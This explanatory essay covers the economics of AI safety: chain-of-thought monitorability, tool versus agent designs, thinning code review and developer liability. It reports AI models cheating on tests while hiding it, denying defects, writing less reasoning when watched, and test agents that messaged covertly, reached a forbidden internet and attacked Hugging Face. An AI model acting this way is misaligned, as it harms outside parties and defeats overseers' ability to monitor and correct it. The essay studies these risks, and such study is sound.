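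It makes sense that better prediction would have this effect, because human writing often skips steps. To predict the last line of a proof whose author left out the middle, a model has to work out something like the middle internally. A model that gets better at this needs to write less when it solves its own problems. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gathers evidence that perplexity and no-CoT ability are strongly correlated, and adds that looping can increase that ability further. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, since larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and more layers. draganover asks all the leading developers to publish, as OpenAI has, the relationship between their models' perplexity and the length of task those models can do without writing anything down.

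In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference between the perplexity figures OpenAI released for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and the move to written reasoning. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, perplexity improved sharply. If better perplexity does make models more capable without written reasoning, then conditions were unusually favourable to readable reasoning in those years and no longer are. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity explains part of the curve's shape, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

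Models' ability to control their reasoning has risen even faster. In March 2026 OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, and the accompanying study looked reassuring. Researchers gave more than 13 models instructions such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the reasoning, and most models complied less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", remarked on its mistake and then used the word four more times. Six months later Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Those three figures come from reasoning of similar length, so a change of test is unlikely to explain the rise.

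The two OpenAI studies have conflicting results on reinforcement learning. In the March study, more training on tasks with checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten, while in the November study reinforcement learning was among the things that could raise it. The effect may depend on which tasks developers use and what they reward, and if so, some of the loss is avoidable. Inc. Russia also reports that in some trials the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. However, when OpenAI's testers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands to software tools.

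Banning looped transformers would therefore remove only one cause of the decline. To hold readability steady by restraint alone, a developer would also have to stop improving its base models, and those improvements are a large part of what it sells. That would be a many times larger sacrifice than giving up loops. The danger is partly limited because hard tasks still need long reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues expect the gravest harms to come from hard tasks. But the difficulty of any particular harmful act stays roughly the same while no-CoT ability grows, so over time models will be able to carry out more such acts without writing out any reasoning.

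### Training a model to write informative reasoning

A developer may be able to train a model to write out its reasoning even when the model could solve the problem silently. The obvious way is to reward the model whenever a monitor correctly predicts its behaviour from that reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes one such scheme, in which one copy of an AI judge reads the reasoning and predicts whether a particular bad outcome will occur, such as the model deliberately giving a wrong answer, and another copy checks the answer. The model earns 4 points if the judge correctly predicts the bad outcome, loses 2 for any wrong prediction, and gets nothing if the judge correctly expects no bad outcome. The model can therefore earn more for a wrong answer it openly plans than for a right one. The paper concedes that the scheme does not guarantee that the model will remain accurate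 in general.

Rewarding the judge's success also gives the model a particular judge to learn, and a model might come to write what that judge likes to read. Anwar and colleagues avoid using a judge in training. Their reward depends on how much the reasoning reveals about the answer:

1. The model answers the same question several times, writing a separate chain of thought each time.
2. The researchers calculate how probable each answer is given its own reasoning, and how probable it is on average across all the chains of thought.
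3. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, adjusted for the length of the answer.

In symbols, for question *x*, reasoning *z*ᵢ and answer *o*ᵢ out of *n* attempts:

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) · log [ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) / ((1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ)) ]

With four attempts, an answer might have a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and almost zero given the other three. The average is about 0.2, so the ratio of the first probability to the average is about 4 and the reward is positive. If the answer is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. Averaged over many attempts, the reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and answer, which is how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

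*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper from some of the same researchers, shows that monitoring requires some mutual information, but that this is not sufficient because a monitor may fail to extract it. For instance, a model could raise its reward by inventing a private code. To discourage the model from changing what words mean, Anwar and colleagues penalise it if a given piece of reasoning starts leading to different answers than before. They also cap the reward for reasoning that is already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative cases.

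They then tried to repair the GPT-OSS-120B model whose reasoning they had compressed. The table gives results at the looser of their two settings for that penalty. The last two columns compare the repaired model with the original and the compressed one.

| Test | Score before compression | Score after | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
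| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

A developer could regain some readability without a new method by sending half its requests to the original model and half to the compressed one. This would recover roughly half the lost score and keep half the savings, so the last two columns would add up to 100. For the repaired model, the two columns add up to about 137 on science and 125 on general knowledge, which is a clearly better trade-off between readability and savings. On competition maths they add up to 96, no better than the simple mixture. Competition maths needs the longest chains of reasoning of the three, so this result should worry anyone hoping to use the method on hard, dangerous tasks.

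The same training did more for models that had learned to hide things. One small model had learned to cheat on programming tests without mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. Before the training, it cheated 86% of the time and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards, it cheated 27% of the time and the monitor caught 37%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85 programs in 100 to about 17, and the share of programs that really worked rose from 11% to 49%. A customer-support model had learned to deny product defects, and the training cut its undetected denials from about 34 in 100 cases to about 2. When the training left out the penalty for changing the meaning of the reasoning, the monitor caught more of the programming model's cheating, but it also raised a false alarm on a fifth of the honest programs, compared with 4% when the penalty was included.

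In these cases the safer model was also the better product, but the researchers had damaged both models on purpose, and undoing deliberate damage may be easier than improving an undamaged model. When they applied the method to the uncompressed GPT-OSS-120B, its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond grew by about 60%, from 71 sentences to 115. The share of reasoning with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. The gains in predicting unsafe answers were clearer on three sets of harmful requests. Anwar and colleagues say they still need to test the method on stronger agents whose faults arose naturally, and to find out whether the gains are compatible with concise reasoning.

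*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes limiting how much a model can reason without writing it down. The model would be trained to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict, so that more of its reasoning has to appear as text. This is nearly the opposite of looping. The model would write more tokens but use less computation on many of them, so the total extra computation might be small. The idea was still untested when it was published, and the researchers were looking for collaborators.

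### Reading the numbers instead of the text

If text becomes less informative, an overseer could look directly at a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In a looped model, the overseer could also record what the model would predict after each pass. Huginn makes each prediction with its two closing layers, so recording one after each of 32 passes would add about 62 layer computations to the usual 132, or 47%. Checking only after every eighth pass would add about 5%. Reading a looped model's intermediate states could therefore add little computation, though it doesn't reveal much. A model that always ran the same number of passes in training might not produce sensible guesses partway through.

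A probe takes even less compute. It is a small formula that researchers fit to activations from many examples to predict one kind of behaviour. Anwar and colleagues used a probe and two AI monitors to predict whether a model with 7 billion weights would answer a harmful request safely. The monitors read the model's reasoning. On the HarmBench test, with safe and unsafe answers given equal weight, the probe was right 71% of the time and the monitors 61% and 64%. The probe was also more accurate than both monitors on the other two tests. Reading activations therefore already works better than reading text for a known kind of misbehaviour in a small model.

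The probe, however, detects only what its makers trained it to detect. A person reading a chain of thought can notice a plan that nobody had thought to look for, which Anwar and colleagues consider a key part of its appeal. Interpretability, the wider effort to explain what happens inside a network, would have to offer something similar before it could replace written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, does not treat any one method as sufficient. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls reading written reasoning useful but fragile, and says it should complement other methods instead of replacing them. It also asks developers to publish standard measurements of monitorability. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring for Astra, but it has relied on the chain of thought so far, and moving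 to a less proven method is itself a drawback.

### When safety work makes a better product

Sometimes a safer design is more profitable, because the work that makes a system safer also makes it sell better. Some writers call this an alignment windfall. Competition then spreads the safer design without an agreement or a law.

The standard example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers developed much of this method to make AI systems do what people want. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that human raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way over answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used the same kind of training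 for ChatGPT, and soon every serious competitor needed it.

Later evidence shows that the market was paying for answers that look right to people, and such answers can be wrong. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators who were short of time but not better at the tasks, so the evaluators approved more wrong answers than before. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes a related effect on reasoning. When a model learns to produce safe-looking answers, the habit may carry over to its chain of thought, even if the developer never judges the chain of thought. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that preceded it.

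The same paper also proposes two changes to training, which together gave better monitorability and better task performance than the usual method. If that holds for large models, developers could make their models easier to monitor without losing performance. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became easier to monitor as a by-product, apparently because they settled into narrower and more predictable ways of reasoning. This gain was smaller when the models trained with longer texts, even where that improved performance, and negligible when the training tasks were too hard. Beyond some point, then, a developer could keep improving performance without any further gain in monitorability.

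Astra's test results are similarly mixed. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was harder to trick into breaking its rules. Customers want both improvements and can notice them. But Astra was also harder to monitor, which matters most in the rare case when something has gone wrong, and few customers would ever see the difference.

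## Agents that act alone against tools that wait for a human

Customers notice how much a system does without asking. A tool that waits for approval lets a person refuse a harmful step, but an agent that acts alone saves the person's time. Safety and profit can therefore conflict over autonomy as well, and here buyers influence the choice directly.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, seems to have introduced the term "tool AI" for systems that wait for a human in a 2011 discussion. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software separates calculation from execution, so programmers can replace the execution with a readable summary. He thought people should picture even very advanced AI this way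 by default.

The essayist Gwern Branwen disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He doubts that tools are reliably safe, since a person who checks every answer can miss a bad one, and people check less as they come to trust the tool. But he mainly argues that tools will lose to agents, because agents are worth more to their users and become more capable by acting.

### What waiting costs

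The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step of a process takes up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up all the other steps can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of decisions.

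As AI models get faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the time needed for a task. Suppose an agent needs 50 minutes for a task and a person needs 10 to check the result. Dropping the check would save a sixth of the total time. If a later model does the task in 5 minutes, the check takes 10 of the 15 minutes, and dropping it would save two thirds. Unless checking also gets faster, a developer or customer that keeps the check gives up a larger speedup with each faster model.

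The human may also stop improving the results. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. In such a task, removing the human improves the product and does no harm. But chess is an easy case, because a bad move hurts only the player who made it and the result soon shows who was right.

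Speed also matters less in most work than in trading. A company with a long queue of tasks can have one person check the results of many agents, in any order, so the delay on a single task hardly matters. The hours people can spend checking then become the limit. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

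### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Branwen's second argument is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to compute and what to learn from. It can decide which parts of an input to attend to, how long to work on a problem, which examples to train on and which outside tools to consult. Developers can also let such a system choose the design of its successor.

A program that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the load at which a beam breaks, somewhere between 0 and 100 tonnes, to within one tonne. If it gets results at random loads, it needs on the order of 100 tests. If it can pick each load, it can try 50 tonnes, then 25 or 75 depending on whether the beam broke, and keep halving the remaining range until it has the answer after seven tests. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/*ε* to log(1/*ε*), where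 *ε* is the error allowed. Real problems rarely split so neatly, but Branwen also gives a practical example. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves of human players, then surpassed all humans by playing against itself.

He adds a short proof that agents cannot be worse than tools. An agent can choose to only answer, as a tool does, so it should match the tool where acting is useless and beat it everywhere else. The proof assumes that the agent has been trained enough to learn when to stop acting.

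This half of Branwen's argument gives developers a strong reason to train models by letting them try things and rewarding success, but a much weaker reason to let the finished model act in the world without human approval. Most of the choices on Branwen's list happen inside the computer. A reasoning model can decide how long to think and still hand its answer to a person who decides what to do with it. AlphaGo's games against itself affected nobody. The case for unsupervised action is stronger when a system can gain knowledge only by acting on the real world, as a robot does when it learns to grip things.

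Much of a model's ability probably comes from predicting enormous amounts of fixed text, which requires no choice of actions. Some object that most of it does, and that an agent is therefore only a small addition to a very capable predictor. If the addition is that small, anyone with a good predictor can easily make it, so the objection gives little reason to expect tools to win.

### Bounded services

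In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) rejects the assumption that highly capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. He starts from how companies produce AI systems, through research and development tasks that developers can automate one by one. The result would be a growing range of services, including services that create new services. Drexler wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence" in his slides for a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019).

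A service is safer than a general agent because it has limits. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises a service as a system that delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. A company looking for a new drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan trials. Each could be better than any human at its own job, and none would need a lasting goal beyond that job. Agents would still exist, as one kind of product among others.

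Dividing a task among bounded services can compete with a general agent only if the overhead is smaller than what the agent saves by doing the whole task. Every handover takes time and loses some context, and something has to decide which service to call next. If a person decides, the time they take limits how much the services can speed up the whole task, as Amdahl's law describes. If another service decides, the arrangement starts to resemble the agent it was meant to replace, though it has more places where someone could inspect or stop it. Limiting a service's task is a different safeguard from requiring approval for each step, because a bounded service can run from start to finish without asking anyone.

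Some buyers will want a system that makes money by whatever means it finds, with almost no supervision, and a set of services that each do one defined job is of little use to them. Drexler's account is most convincing for ordinary production, where customers know what result they want. There, limiting a service to one job may be only a small drawback, and customers may prefer it because a bounded job is easier to price and check.

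### A system that predicts and does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his co-authors propose building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions and attach a probability to each answer, so its answers would show uncertainty where a current model might be confidently wrong. They intend the system to explain the world from observation, whereas developers train current models to imitate or please people.

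The proposed Scientist AI has two uses, which face different commercial tests. As a research assistant, it would help people make discoveries but leave the experiments to them. To compete, it would have to predict about as well as an agent that costs the same and can run its own experiments, and its answers would have to be valuable enough that customers accept the delay of acting on them by hand. This would be difficult in fast-moving work.

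As a guard, the tool would estimate the chance that an agent's next action does serious harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. It wouldn't have to compete with agents, because developers would sell the two together. It would have to be accurate about rare events and fast enough not to slow the agent much, and running it must cost far less than the agent earns. This is the more commercially promising of the two uses, but relying on it means accepting that agents will be everywhere.

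*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on a discussion forum, describes a problem for any system that only answers questions. If its owner asks for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. An honest answer could then be to let the AI carry out the plan. The system could give this advice without wanting power, and an owner with competitors has a reason to follow it.

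### Review at a company that doubled its output

Software development is the best place to test these arguments, because agents have advanced furthest there and the work leaves records. Programmers normally submit changes as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague checks before it is added to the shared code. An agent can write the whole change alone, but somebody still has to approve it.

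He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to this check at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per person within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on the tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers compared the change in each one's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same that month.

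Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but only part of this rise was due to AI. The more cautious estimate, which excludes company-wide effects, is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

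| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give. A rough estimate from these figures is that about four times as many changes as before received no written human comment, and about nine times as many received no human review at all. Late in the period, the company began letting some changes through with only AI review and automatic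 approval.

These results closely fit the economic half of Branwen's argument. Human checking became the slowest step, and the company met its target largely by letting more work skip it. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from a first human review to acceptance.

It is less clear that this caused problems. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that such measures miss outages, slow-growing defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also chose when to apply the AI label, and may have given AI the safer changes. This was one enthusiastic firm with an unlimited budget, and it did not assign developers to use AI at random,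 so the gain is best taken as an upper bound.

Thin review also occurs outside this company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to, and found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For purely human work, core members got the faster approval and lighter scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar evidence that many AI-written pull requests get no review, along with an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-written. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company, so the extra effort per change may depend on the project. People could be skipping many changes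 and spending longer on those they do check.

### Agents without visible profits

If agents were clearly better products, the companies using them should be earning more. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%.

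Over the same year, the share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at 37%. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant, the same as the year before. About one in five said that running costs had limited their use of AI. At He's company, monthly spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

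The profit question covered every kind of AI, so the flat result doesn't prove that agents are unprofitable. It may also be too early to see gains, since developers in He's study needed about nine months of use to double their output. Respondents were estimating, so they could easily miss small effects. Still, the survey gives no sign that companies that refused agents were already falling behind on profit. Firms are adopting agents before there is evidence that they raise profit, perhaps because they expect gains or fear that rivals will get them first. That fear can spread a risky design before it has a proven advantage.

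Human approval does not seem to be simply a handicap. The most successful 6% of respondents were about 2.7 times as likely as the rest to be scaling up agents other than coding agents. They were also more likely to have rules for when a person must check a model's output, and to be working to reduce the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions. The survey cannot establish that the rules caused the profits, but it does show that companies can use many agents and still keep people in the process if they decide in advance where people are needed.

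### What unsupervised agents did in July 2026

The clearest evidence of the harm autonomous agents can do came from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and the attack came mainly from a research model that it did not intend to release.

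METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. In under a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, assigning one another jobs. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

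No person told them to do any of this. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They had worked out the hidden codes early, but believed the scoring program would also check how they got them. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Branwen's proof assumes an agent that has learned when to stop. These agents had not, and OpenAI reports that they rarely gave up even when a task looked hopeless.

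One agent noted in its chain of thought that attacking an outside company was "potentially outside intended scope". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent, rather than a human, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

A person asked to approve an attack on an outside company would presumably have refused. Nobody could have approved every step of a test that launched tens of thousands of agents, but a rule requiring consent before an agent touched an outsider's systems would have produced few requests. Such a rule would still need a barrier the agents could not get around, since OpenAI had already forbidden these agents to use the internet and they reached it anyway. People were also slow to notice. A team at OpenAI had seen signs of messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled a later security problem did not grasp what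 those signs meant. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July.

Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was investigating itself. METR's team had six days on site, covered mainly 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. The incident also happened in a test of hacking ability with safeguards reduced, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary office work would behave this way.

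OpenAI responded by delaying some of its training, tightening isolation, and devoting much more computing power to automated monitoring of chains of thought. It argues that safeguards must now work as fast as the agents do. That probably rules out having a person check each step, so safety depends more on keeping the models' reasoning readable.

### Where people still approve

Companies have adopted agents most clearly for writing software, and even there only partly. In McKinsey's survey, chatbots remain the most widely scaled AI tool, at 47% of organisations, compared with about two in ten for agents and a similar share for coding agents. A chatbot's answer normally does nothing until a person uses it, so for most companies AI is still mainly a tool in Karnofsky's sense. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade publication's report on the same survey, shows that agent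 use by department is highest in IT, at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%, and lowest in manufacturing, at 3%.

One likely reason is that software mistakes are unusually easy to catch and undo, since automatic tests can check a change within minutes and engineers can reverse a bad one. A mistake on a factory line may be harder to reverse. The incentive to use agents also varies within software. At He's company, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Where agents save little time, a company gives up little by keeping people in charge of the work.

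People can also keep approving changes after they stop checking them. In April 2026 a person still approved about two thirds of the changes at that company, but in roughly seven out of ten of those cases the person wrote nothing.

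## Why the developer does not bear the whole cost of a risky design

A reviewer who approves a change without reading it saves time, and someone else may bear the consequences if the change later fails. A developer choosing an architecture is in a similar position. Under the basic rule, used earlier in the example of the $5 million saving, a developer considering the risky design compares *G*, its yearly gain from lower costs or higher sales, with *λH*. Here *H* is still the added expected harm, but now per year, and *λ* (lambda) is the developer's share of that harm, previously called *s*.

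The developer adopts the design if *G* > *λH*, but society does better without it if *G* < *H*. When *G* lies between *λH* and *H*, the developer adopts a design that does more harm than good.

Suppose a risky design gains a developer $200 million a year but adds three percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected yearly harm, *H*, is then 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million. If *λ* is 0.2, the developer weighs its $200 million gain against $60 million of that harm and adopts the design. Society gains $200 million but loses an expected $300 million, so it is $100 million a year worse off.

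The developer would reject the design only if *λ* exceeded 200/300, or two thirds. A reform that raised *λ* from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase the developer's share of the harm to $150 million, and the developer would still adopt the design.

The rule treats the developer's gain as society's gain, which is only roughly right. If the developer passes some of the saving on in lower prices, customers gain as well. If part of *G* is sales taken from competitors, society gains less than the developer does. The harm is harder to estimate than the gain, and a different estimate can change the answer. If the design adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident instead of three, *H* is only $100 million and the design is a net gain for society.

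Harm can affect a developer through damages it has to pay, customers it loses, or investigations and delays. All of these count towards *λ*.

### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

A developer can lose no more than it owns. Economists call a person or firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what it owes for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might face liability of $100,000 and will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million.

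A developer with $2 billion would therefore have a *λ* of at most 0.2 for the $10 billion accident, even if every victim sued and won. It would need more than $6.7 billion for damages alone to change its choice. In general, people who could pay for all the harm they might do take up a risky activity only when its benefit exceeds the expected harm, and people who could not pay take it up too often (Shavell 2005).

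Developers also take too little care after adopting a risky design. Suppose a testing programme costs $50 million a year and cuts the added chance of the accident from three percentage points to two. The programme is worthwhile because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But a developer with $2 billion can lose no more than that, so the tests reduce its own expected loss by only $20 million, and it skips them.

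This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell shows that this gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful. If a court would count the testing as reasonable care, the developer will spend $50 million on it to avoid $60 million of expected liability. It then owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so it adopts the design and gains $150 million after testing costs, while other people bear $200 million of expected harm. Society still loses $50 million a year, unless the court treats the choice of design itself as careless.

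Whether AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, depends on the company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers would go bankrupt if they suddenly owed $20 billion, a figure he chose because it is about the most that insurers could cover for one company.

| Company | Finances as Trout found them, mostly from 2025 | Judgment-proof at $20 billion? |
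|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | net assets of hundreds of billions each | extremely unlikely |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion revenue in 2024, valued at $300 billion | unclear, depends on whether investors would put in more |
| Anthropic | about $2 billion annualised revenue, valued at about $60 billion | plausible, though it might be able to raise the money |
| xAI | $100 million annualised revenue, backed by Elon Musk | considerably less so than other startups |
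| Mistral, Cohere | about $30 million and $100 million revenue | plausible |

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the biggest startups, could probably now survive a $20 billion judgment if recent revenue reports are even roughly right. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relied on one. But an AI disaster could cost far more than $20 billion. A company able to find $50 billion would still have a *λ* of at most 0.25 for a disaster costing $200 billion.

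Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, previously argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem. He now thinks other pressures matter more, partly because the simple theory ignores the future profits a company loses if it goes bankrupt. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against accidents. This is only an intuition, but it suggests that making developers richer or better insured would not be enough.

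Insurance does not currently fill the gap for the worst accidents. According to Trout, developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A company that expects bankruptcy to cap its losses has little reason to buy more insurance. In Shavell's example, seven tenths of the premium for full insurance would cover losses that the person with $30,000 would never have had to pay.

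If a disaster is big enough, the government may pay for part of it by containing the damage, helping victims, or rescuing a company it considers essential. Trout finds that the US government ultimately gave the companies behind the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill little such help, though they did rely on its emergency services.

### Harm that is late or hard to trace

A company with ample money pays nothing if its victims never take it to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, and distinguish it from the problem of a defendant who cannot pay. When both problems occur, their effects multiply. If victims hold the developer responsible for half of its accidents, and it can pay 40% of the damage each time, the share of the damage it bears, *λ*, is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

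It is often hard to hold a developer responsible for harm from AI because a user comes between the developer and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that negligence generally requires the harm to be foreseeable, but agents may cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. A developer can also argue that a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards broke the chain of causation.

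Contracts and legal costs reduce liability further. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) looks at companies that sell legal help from AI. These companies often limit their liability in their terms of service. Many of their customers turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer, so they can hardly afford a lawsuit to establish what went wrong inside the system. Such a company can also serve thousands of people with few staff and little money, so one systematic error could cost its users far more than the company owns.

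A design that writes down less of its reasoning can make harm harder to trace, because it leaves less for courts, monitors, and investigators like those who reconstructed the Hugging Face attack to examine. Unless courts hold the missing record against the developer, such a design could lower *λ* while raising *H*.

Cash machines show how much the burden of proof matters. According to Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, when an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. The banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Disputed withdrawals are frequent and small, so the banks learned quickly,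 whereas a developer might never see the rare accident it failed to prevent.

A delay before the harm occurs also shrinks the developer's share of the cost. To investors who want a return of 15% a year, a loss of $100 million ten years from now counts for about $25 million today. At the 3% rate a government might use, it counts for about $74 million. Managers may give it still less weight, since they hold their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter. Many AI companies are also startups that lose money and need to show rapid growth to raise more funding. Trout thinks the most salient threat to survival for many of them is falling behind, not a rare accident.

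He adds that startup founders tend to be overconfident, which is a separate problem from a low *λ*. If the developer in the first example believed the design added one point of risk instead of three, it would estimate the harm at $100 million and adopt the design even if it expected to pay for all the damage.

### What buyers can see

Customers who would pay extra for the safer design first have to know which one it is. They can look up a model's price and test its abilities in an afternoon, but they will learn almost nothing that way about the risk of a disaster that happens once in 30 years.

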